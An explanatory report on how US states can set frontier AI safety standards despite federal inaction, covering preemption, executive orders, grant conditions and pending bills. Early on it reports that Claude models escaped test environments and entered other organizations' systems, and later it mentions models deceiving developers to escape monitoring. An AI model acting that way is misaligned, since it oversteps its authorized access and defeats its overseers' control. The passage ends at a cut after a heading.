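# How US states can set AI safety standards, alone or together, when the federal government holds back

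## Background: who makes rules for advanced AI in the United States

State AI safety standards are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to look for catastrophic risks, reduce them and tell the state when something goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. Congress has passed no general law on the subject, and since 2025 the White House has mostly favored voluntary commitments and opposed state rules. Congress could still limit or block state standards, so states' room to act depends largely on what the federal government has done and what legal force those actions have.

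### Frontier models and the harms at issue

An AI model is a program that developers train by having a computer work through an enormous set of examples and adjust billions of numbers until the program handles them well. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Lawmakers usually identify these models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies. The usual figure is 10^26 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Computation is only a rough measure of capability, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. Drafters still like it because a company can calculate the number before anyone has tested the model.

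Frontier safety laws target rare and very large harms, in which a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carries out a major cyberattack, or escapes its developer's control. Most state AI legislation addresses other issues. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that state legislators are concentrating on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decision-making.

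Small versions of the control problem have already occurred. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). People disagree about how much to infer from these incidents. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" (ARI, 2026). President Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026). The incidents are good evidence that developers'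 containment sometimes fails, but much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Who can do what

Congress has the widest power. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce among the states, including products sold nationwide, and a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. But Congress has so far stalled on frontier models. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two weeks later, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the technology had outpaced the proposals of the House's own AI task force and that consensus was "elusive".

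The president directs the executive branch. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It can impose a duty on a private company only where a statute already gives the president or an agency that authority, and it cannot repeal a state law. The next president can also revoke it in an afternoon. Several agencies hold a piece of AI policy:

- The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for safety.
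- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) deal with hacking, the first mainly from the side of intelligence and the second from the side of civilian defense.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues unfair and deceptive business practices.
- The Justice Department prosecutes crimes and can take states to court.

States have general authority to protect their residents' health and safety, and they don't need Congress to grant it. Legislatures use this authority by passing bills, which governors sign or veto. Governors can also direct state agencies by executive order, but not companies in general. In the month before October 1, 2026, governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia issued AI orders or took similar steps, Sloan reported, and Maryland's Wes Moore, a Democrat, began assembling a bipartisan group of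 governors with Indiana's Mike Braun, a Republican. Attorneys general enforce state law, including general consumer-protection law that predates AI. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

There are good arguments for regulating advanced AI through a federal statute rather than state laws. A developer may train a model in one state, run it in a second and sell it in all fifty, and a failure could do damage anywhere in the world. Federal agencies also have resources that no state has, including classified knowledge of foreign hackers and weapons programs. And complying with several different state laws costs more than complying with one. But these arguments are weaker as reasons to have no statute while Congress fails to agree on one. Moore takes roughly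 this position, saying that without federal leadership, "the governors cannot just sit on our hands."

Much of the fight concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption is express when Congress bars states by statute from regulating a subject. It is implied when a company could not obey both laws at once, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. Congress can also set a federal floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which is a maximum that they may not. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within three days, a state could shorten the deadline to one day only if the federal rule were a floor. ARI and its cosigners asked the Senate for a strong floor and warned it against trading away strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

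### From the Biden order to the campaign against state laws

President Biden made the first broad federal attempt to set rules for advanced AI on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110. Much of it relied on voluntary commitments, and CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, calls it a light-touch approach that fell short of what many experts wanted. Its one real obligation, imposed under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, was for developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. The order's interim threshold for these models was 10^26 operations, which state drafters later adopted.

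Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in a second order reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan to replace it.

While they were writing it, Congress came close to blocking most state AI laws. The House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, which would have limited the states without setting a federal standard. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators were less united than that count implies, since Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted for removal after a compromise on a shorter version collapsed. Federal preemption remained possible after the vote.

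The AI Action Plan followed later in July. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting and drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The plan was deregulatory. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as a call for "examining and removing onerous regulations".

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' federal funding. Its stated aim was to spare companies from inconsistent and costly state rules. The order did not repeal any state law. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), of the law firm Latham & Watkins, expected the effort to face legal hurdles and called its full impact uncertain.

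### The turn toward testing in 2026

The administration's attitude to AI models changed in the spring of 2026, as the models became better at finding weaknesses in software. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House had spent a year dismantling Biden's safety work and was now negotiating oversight with the leading companies, which cooperated in part "to avoid more draconian steps". In May several companies agreed to let the government examine models before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, officials were not blocking releases, but the reviews could influence how and when a model came out.

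Trump put a version of this into an executive order on June 2. An earlier draft had provided for a 90-day review, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final one allowed 30. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following procedure:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA build a classified process for measuring how capable a model is at cyber operations.
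2. The director of the NSA decides where the threshold lies for a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

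The 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The classified test measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might not qualify as a frontier model under the federal definition. State definitions can cover different models because they rely on a published quantity of computation instead.

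The order also left out CAISI. The center had been testing models since the Biden administration and had just announced new agreements with developers when officials told it to take the announcement down, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, kept a consulting role.

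A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House briefed a select group of companies on August 4 and had no plans to publish the framework. Two days later, Fortune (2026) found that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Smaller and open-source developers worried that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules to suit themselves. Some secrecy is defensible, since a published hacking test would give attackers and careless developers something to train against. But a state legislature cannot sensibly accept compliance with a federal standard as a substitute for compliance with its own if it cannot read the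 federal one.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, after a series of disclosed incidents, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the administration also called a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (later accounts list SpaceX instead). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI" and ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

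According to Mascellino, the accord describes four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how far they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. This monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to outside systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the problems it finds get fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

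The accord describes good practice in terms fairly close to what safety advocates ask for, but Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it when a company falls short. Trump called it "morally binding". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended it as a start: "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do."

Trump followed this up on October 4 by announcing a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as its heads. Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson is one of three vice chairs. Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organizations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hashim and Irwin reported that at its first meeting the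 force commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and assigned vice chair Emil Michael to set up incident reporting.

The accord had no dates, but on December 3 the SI Force and the companies agreed on deadlines, which the White House published in a statement on X (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The schedule sets no date for the auditor to finish any work, so a company could meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract.

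CAISI's position has become less clear. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its officials were asked in the fall to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that raised concerns about the center's independence. That independence matters to any state that hopes to rely on federal test results, because those results are less useful if testers can't report bad news.

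### What is binding in December 2026

| Federal measure | Whom it legally binds | Consequence for a developer that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order on state AI laws | Federal agencies | None; its targets are the states |
| June 2026 testing framework | The agencies that had to build it | None in the order |
| September 2026 accord | Nobody | No enforcement mechanism |
| SI Force deadlines | Nobody | None announced |
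| Criminal law on hacking and fraud | Everyone | Prosecution |

In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The law against such break-ins was already in force, applies after the damage is done, and mostly depends on what a person intended. It is unsettled whether that law covers a developer whose model breaks into a system unprompted. There may be one indirect way to enforce the accord. If a company publicly claimed to have hired an independent auditor but had not, the FTC or a state attorney general might treat the claim as deceptive. That would punish the false statement without requiring an audit.

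*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, suggests stronger federal control. It describes a Senate bill that would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and adds that this would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". The published documents do not show that approval is legally required now. Section 3(c) of the June order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and no published order or statute appears to give any official a veto. The article may be referring to pre-release testing in which all the biggest developers take part. Or companies may be waiting for informal approval because they fear the consequences of releasing a model without it. Outsiders can't tell which, because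 the framework is secret. Either way, a developer that released a frontier model today without asking would not break any published federal safety rule.

Washington is still accommodating toward AI developers on legal duties. It has imposed no general safety obligation on them since Trump revoked Biden's order, and the companies won a shorter review period in June. In late September Trump was still opposing federal legislation and praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Washington was also accommodating in its scrutiny of developers for most of 2025, but that description has since become misleading. Federal officials now test models before release, are setting up incident reporting, and have set deadlines for promises that the companies would probably not have made two years ago. A president can apply or drop this sort of pressure quickly.

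The administration has not been at all accommodating toward the states, as its December 2025 order shows. Congress may be moving the other way. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would preempt stronger state laws. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

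## Finding out what the federal government can block

Because federal statutes override conflicting state laws under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a state's lawyers first look for a federal statute that conflicts with their bill. If they find none, they ask whether Congress has already given the president or an agency power over the subject. They then look at lawsuits, grant money and unpassed bills. As of December 2026, this search turns up little that would stop a frontier safety law, but Congress could change that with a single statute.

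### Looking for a statute

Express preemption is the easiest kind to check because Congress has to write it into a statute. Section 230 of the Communications Act, for example, protects websites from liability for what their users post and overrides inconsistent state laws. It is unlikely to block a state law that makes a developer publish its own safety plan, because such a law does not hold the developer responsible for anyone else's words. No federal statute in force has a clause aimed at state AI safety laws.

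Conflicts between state and federal law are harder to spot because they depend on the facts. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Suppose a state required developers to give outside auditors full access to every model, and one auditor employed foreign nationals. While such an order was in force, the developer could not obey both governments. The federal order would override the state's requirement to give that access, but the rest of the audit law would stand. A drafter can avoid the conflict by excusing developers from giving any access that federal law forbids.

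Congress can also regulate a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room. The standard example is nuclear safety, which the Supreme Court held in 1983 that only the federal government may regulate, although states may still refuse new reactors for economic reasons. Federal AI law is far less extensive. Andy Jung, in a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell could displace state law without saying so, by making CAISI the center of federal authority. That seems unlikely, because the bill concerns "voluntary best practices" and courts usually look for binding rules before they conclude that Congress has taken over a field.

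Inaction by Congress does not preempt anything. In 1988 the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico regulate gasoline prices after federal oil controls had lapsed, because no statute remained to displace the local rules. A company can make a better argument where Congress told an agency to decide and the agency concluded that there should be no rule. Bills that stalled in committee are not decisions of that sort. By the same logic, the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium gives states no protection in court. (The Constitution also limits states directly, chiefly through the First Amendment and the Dormant Commerce Clause, even when Congress has done nothing. That is a separate inquiry.)

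### Orders and agencies without a statute

A president generally cannot override state law alone. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that George W. Bush could not order Texas courts to reopen a murder case to comply with an international ruling, because neither a statute nor a directly enforceable treaty gave him that power. The Court recognizes a narrow exception for agreements with foreign governments, which it applied in 2003 to strike down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance. The September accord does not qualify because its other parties are companies.

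A federal agency can preempt state law on a subject if Congress has given it authority over that subject. The closest precedent is the fight over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its own net-neutrality rules and tried to forbid states from writing replacements. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the blanket ban on state rules because the FCC had just disclaimed the authority to regulate the subject itself. California's net-neutrality law later took effect. Since 2024 courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which makes it riskier for an agency to claim authority that a statute doesn't clearly give it.

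The December 2025 order formally respects these limits. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the administration to "act with the Congress" on a national standard, and section 9 confines agencies to what existing law allows. In the meantime, the order gives agencies several ways to pressure states.

### What the December 2025 order has produced

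Jung found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

| Tool | Who acts | Due | Position on June 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | Justice Department | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; active in one case |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce | March 11 | Not published |
| Notice on broadband funds | Commerce | March 11 | Not published |
| Policy statement on deception | FTC | March 11 | Not published, though promised "very soon" in April |
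| Proceeding on an AI disclosure standard | FCC | 90 days after Commerce's list | Waiting for the list |
| Recommendations to Congress | White House advisers | No date | Published in March |

Any of the missing documents may have appeared since June, so a state's lawyers would need to check the agencies' dockets before relying on a document's absence.

Commerce's list would identify state laws to target but would not invalidate them. The broadband notice and the FCC proceeding both depend on the list, so one missed deadline delayed all three tools. Under section 4, the list must include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. Frontier safety laws are vulnerable on the second ground because they mostly require disclosure. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that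 Colorado's is the only state law the order criticizes by name.

The FCC would be in a weak position to block state AI standards. Its statute covers communication by wire and radio, and training a model is neither. The order asks it only to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a standard, so a binding rule would be a long way off. States could also cite the 2019 net-neutrality ruling to challenge such a rule.

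The FTC's task rests on the theory that a state law requiring false outputs would force a company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. Even if courts accepted that theory, it would have little bearing on catastrophic-risk laws. A developer might train a model to refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, but a refusal isn't a false statement. A policy statement also lacks the force of a rule, and judges would decide for themselves whether the state and federal laws conflicted.

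That leaves the task force, whose job is to challenge state laws that are inconsistent with the president's policy. The department still has to show that a law violates the Constitution or a federal statute, because inconsistency with a policy is not a legal claim. Jung adds that litigation can deal with only one law at a time and that the department faces greater obstacles when it sues without a private company as plaintiff.

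Under Section 8 of the order, White House advisers were to recommend that Congress preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data-center infrastructure and a state's own purchasing of AI. These exceptions don't cover frontier safety, and they don't restrict the task force or the funding conditions. Despite the threat, state legislatures were regulating AI increasingly often six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

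### Whether grant conditions would hold

The order threatens two kinds of federal funding. Section 5(a) would make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021. This is the money left after a state has paid for building connections. Section 5(b) tells every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting law could then keep a grant by signing an agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

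The Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, so an agency needs a statute that lets it add conditions to a grant. During Trump's first term, several appeals courts blocked immigration conditions on police grants because they found no such statute, although one upheld them. The order applies the broadband condition only to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so it too depends on a statute.

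If the agency does have authority, the tests come from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5 percent of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Supreme Court allowed it. Applied to the broadband condition, the tests come out as follows:

1. *The spending must serve the general welfare.* Courts defer to Congress on this, and broadband passes easily.
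2. *The condition must be clear when the state accepts the money.* Congress wrote nothing about AI laws into the program, and Commerce announced each state's share in June 2023, long before the order. This is probably the states' best argument under *Dole*.
3. *The condition must relate to the purpose of the program.* Drinking ages bear directly on highway safety. A safety framework for a frontier model has very little to do with laying fiber. The order tries to supply a connection by requiring Commerce to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects. Courts have rarely struck down a condition on this ground, however.
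4. *The condition must not require states to violate the Constitution.* Declining to regulate AI violates nobody's rights, so the condition passes.
5. *The pressure must not amount to compulsion.* South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

The Court found coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where Congress had threatened to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, worth more than 10 percent of a typical state budget, if the state refused to expand the program. Broadband money is far smaller. California's entire share was a one-time payment of about $1.86 billion, well under one percent of the state's annual spending. A state would have a serious coercion argument only if many agencies used section 5(b) against it at once.

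So the broadband condition looks vulnerable to challenges over the agency's authority and the notice states received, but not over the amount of money at stake. A condition announced before a new grant competition, under a statute that gives the agency wide discretion, would be much harder to defeat in court. A state can assess its risk in advance by listing the grants it expects over the next few years and reading the statute that authorizes each one. A broadband office's fear of losing money may still influence the legislature more than the legal merits do.

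### The Colorado case

The task force's first target was an anti-discrimination law rather than a frontier safety law. Colorado's SB24-205, signed in May 2024 and due to take effect on June 30, 2026, was meant to stop automated systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued Attorney General Philip Weiser in federal court in Colorado on April 9, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. xAI argued in part that the law restricts free expression, according to Board Stewardship's *U.S. Justice Department Backs xAI In Colorado AI Law Dispute*.

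The federal government joined the suit on April 24, filing a complaint that asked the court to declare the law invalid and block it. According to PPC Land (2026), this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law. Its claim rested on the Equal Protection Clause. Colorado required companies to guard against unintended discrimination but exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination", as the Justice Department quoted the law. The department argued that the state was thereby compelling discrimination in some cases and authorizing it in others.

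No court decided whether that was right. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the case was pending, and xAI agreed not to seek an injunction until the state finished writing its rules, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause that protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after a ruling on the injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that all the parties had asked for the pause, citing the possibility that legislators would replace the law, so Jung is generous in counting it as the task force's first win.

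By June 22, Colorado lawmakers had advanced a bill to repeal the statute and enact a narrower one, and Jung expected Governor Jared Polis to sign it. Repeal would probably leave the court with nothing to decide about the original law. It is unclear whether the case has formally ended or whether anyone has challenged a replacement.

The equal-protection claim does not apply to frontier safety laws, because a duty to publish a safety framework or report a stolen model does not treat people differently by race or sex. The speech claim could apply, since companies would be compelled to publish the framework. Other states can learn more from the tactics on both sides. A company with an obvious stake sued, the federal government supported the suit, and the state, whose law was still changing, chose not to defend it immediately. A state with a settled statute and finished rules would have less reason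 to agree to a pause.

### The preemption clauses in Congress

The bills in Congress matter more than any of this, and their preemption clauses have narrowed considerably. The failed 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit" or "restrict" AI models and systems. *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), from Representative Michael Baumgartner's office, describes the five-year freeze on new state and local AI mandates that he proposed in September 2025.

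In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens". That is more a goal than a usable legal test, since which laws it would block depends on who decides what is undue. A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn the same month would have preempted state laws that conflict with its provisions.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a more specific proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and have a licensed independent verification organization audit their practices every six months. CAISI would move out of its parent agency, get $100 million a year and oversee the system. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from passing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development"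 of an AI model, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could keep laws of general applicability, such as ordinary consumer-protection law, and laws on what happens after deployment.

Some commentators read the clause as covering only the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and others like them. Bullock doubts that courts would agree, because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and no precedent limits its meaning. An explanatory document from Trahan's own office went beyond the narrow reading. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the document listed a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking as preempted. It described the three frontier laws as "federalized" rather than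 preempted, a distinction the bill does not make. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards.

A federal clause protecting model developers from state rules would probably survive an objection from states that Congress cannot order a legislature not to legislate. The Supreme Court did strike down a federal ban on states authorizing sports betting for that reason in 2018. But it also explained that a clause addressed to states is valid if its real effect is to give private parties a right to operate free of state rules, as Congress did for airlines.

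After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to Trahan's office, the bill now preempted state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues it addressed, and left state authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement intact. The change won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill would displace state safeguards.

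The trend has not run in one direction. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, and federal power to block unsafe models, with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The three main frontier bills of December, by contrast, are the ones that leave stronger state laws standing. Hashim and colleagues describe them as follows:

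- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organizations. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of this version.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before release and also relies on outside verifiers.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies and make models meet federal standards. It would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, which could include a ban on fully automated AI research.

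A floor like this gives states less certainty than it seems to. State and federal duties can differ without either being clearly stronger. For instance, the state laws require actual harm for some critical safety incidents, and the June draft's definition did not. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, which the state laws cover. Courts can also find a conflict despite a clause that saves state law, as the Supreme Court did in a 2000 case about airbags. If a federal regulator licensed a model and a state then banned it, the developer would argue that Congress meant the license to settle the matter.

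These bills also have little time left, because any that are not enacted will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, with different preemption clauses if they like. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

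### An audit duty and a chatbot rule under the June draft

Two examples make the phrase "specifically regulating the development" easier to judge. Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Another state might require chatbot companies to remind children every few hours that they are talking to a machine.

The June draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training the model, and evaluating whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. An audit of whether the developer followed its safety framework would examine much of this work. The exemption for general laws does not cover Illinois's audit duty, because the duty is specific to AI developers. The draft would therefore block most of the duty. Illinois could try to keep the part that covers monitoring of models already in public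 use, but auditors would then check a company's response to problems without checking the tests that should have caught them. There would also be a dispute over whether using a model only inside the company counts as deployment.

The chatbot reminder would almost certainly survive, because it governs how a company offers a service to the public. The result could change if the state instead required the company to train its model not to encourage self-harm and to test it before release. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says of chatbot laws generally that the line gets harder to draw once a law reaches into training or pre-release testing. A careful drafter would prohibit companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm and let them choose how to comply. The law would then regulate the service, even though a company might well retrain its model to comply.

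The other proposals would treat the same two rules differently:

| Proposal | Illinois audit duty | Chatbot reminder for children |
|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March | Unclear; depends on what counts as an undue burden | Probably stands |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Mostly falls for three years | Stands |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Falls, if the federal audit regime covers the same risks | Stands |
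| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, December | Stands where stronger than the federal duty | Stands |

### Whether Congress should preempt now

Supporters of preemption usually argue first that rules should be uniform, a point the sponsors of the June draft emphasized, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This argument is not yet strong for frontier laws. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the three state laws as substantially identical, so complying with all three should not cost much more than complying with one. The argument would be stronger if states began to require different tests or set conflicting conditions for release.

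Federal capacity is a better argument for preemption. California cannot make a developer write a good safety framework. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with the state's law by publishing a cursory one. Illinois lets developers pay their own auditors but gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for those auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. A federal regulator could license auditors, police conflicts of interest and set minimum quality standards. But it could do all of this with state laws still in force, so capacity is a reason for a federal law and only indirectly a reason for preemption.

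The link between preemption and federal safety rules is political. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan accepted it in return for a serious safety regime. The December bills drop that bargain and have one Republican sponsor among them. Even in the new Congress, a bill will probably need Republican votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and Trump's signature. If getting those requires preemption, a state that refuses to give up its own law on any terms may help prevent a better federal one. This is the hardest argument for states to answer. Bullock, who supports strong federal safety rules, thinks trading the state frontier laws for equivalent federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise".

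But the trade has to be equivalent, and the timing is a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that preemption can take effect quickly, while the evaluation methods and qualified assessors a federal regime needs do not exist yet. The June draft gave developers a year before their first audit. Meanwhile, states would have lost their own laws and had to wait three years to enforce them again. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in *What They’re Saying* from Lori Trahan's office, praised the July bill but asked that state laws remain until their federal replacements are ready.

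AI can also change a lot in three years, and a state that discovered a new danger in training during that time could not pass a law specifically against it, however urgent the danger. It would have to rely on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns, according to Bullock. Companies would also have a strong incentive to argue in court that an undefined phrase like "specifically regulating" covers laws the sponsors never meant to touch. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove preemption from the plan. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that they included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, so the objection is hard to dismiss as partisan.

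Better drafting could meet much of the objection. Congress could leave each state duty in force until an equivalent federal duty, at least as strict, becomes enforceable. That would keep the bargain and remove the gap. States would still want a way to act in an emergency, because this change would not let them respond to dangers Congress had failed to foresee. Without such changes, the case against preempting now is stronger. Bullock considered the June draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but still judged it "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause.

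## Drafting a rule that survives a company's constitutional challenge

A company can defeat a state AI law even when no federal statute conflicts with it, because the Constitution limits what states can do. An AI developer would probably rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, which protects interstate trade from state barriers and excessive burdens, and on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. A state that requires disclosures about models offered to its residents should win the commerce argument and has a reasonable chance of winning the speech argument, but a state will probably lose if it tries to restrict research in other states.

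### The dormant Commerce Clause step by step

From Congress's power over interstate commerce, courts infer that states may not obstruct that commerce even while Congress leaves the power unused, or "dormant". The leading modern decision is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). A judge who followed it would put these questions to an AI safety law:

1. *Does the law discriminate against out-of-state firms?* If so, it is almost always invalid. Judges look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there, and the Supreme Court struck the order down because companies could do the packing more efficiently elsewhere. A rule that only in-state firms may audit AI models would have the same defect.
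2. *Does it control conduct wholly outside the state?* A state cannot directly regulate dealings between outsiders who have no connection to it. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four justices refused to enforce an Illinois securities law on this ground.
3. *Is the burden on interstate commerce "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits?* This is the balancing test from *Pike*, and it applies to laws that treat everyone alike. The challenger must show a substantial burden before the judge weighs anything. Judges may also ask whether the state could have achieved its aim with less effect on other states.

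A law can mostly affect out-of-state companies without discriminating against them. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running gas stations, even though Maryland had no oil producers of its own. So a state with no frontier developers can still regulate them, as long as it would treat a local one the same way.

Congress can lift these restrictions by authorizing state laws that would otherwise violate them, but it must do so in unmistakable terms. In a 1982 case about New Hampshire's hydroelectric power, the Court held that a clause merely preserving state authority was not enough. The clauses preserving stronger state laws in the December 2026 federal bills would therefore probably not protect those laws from a dormant Commerce Clause challenge.

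### What the pork case changed

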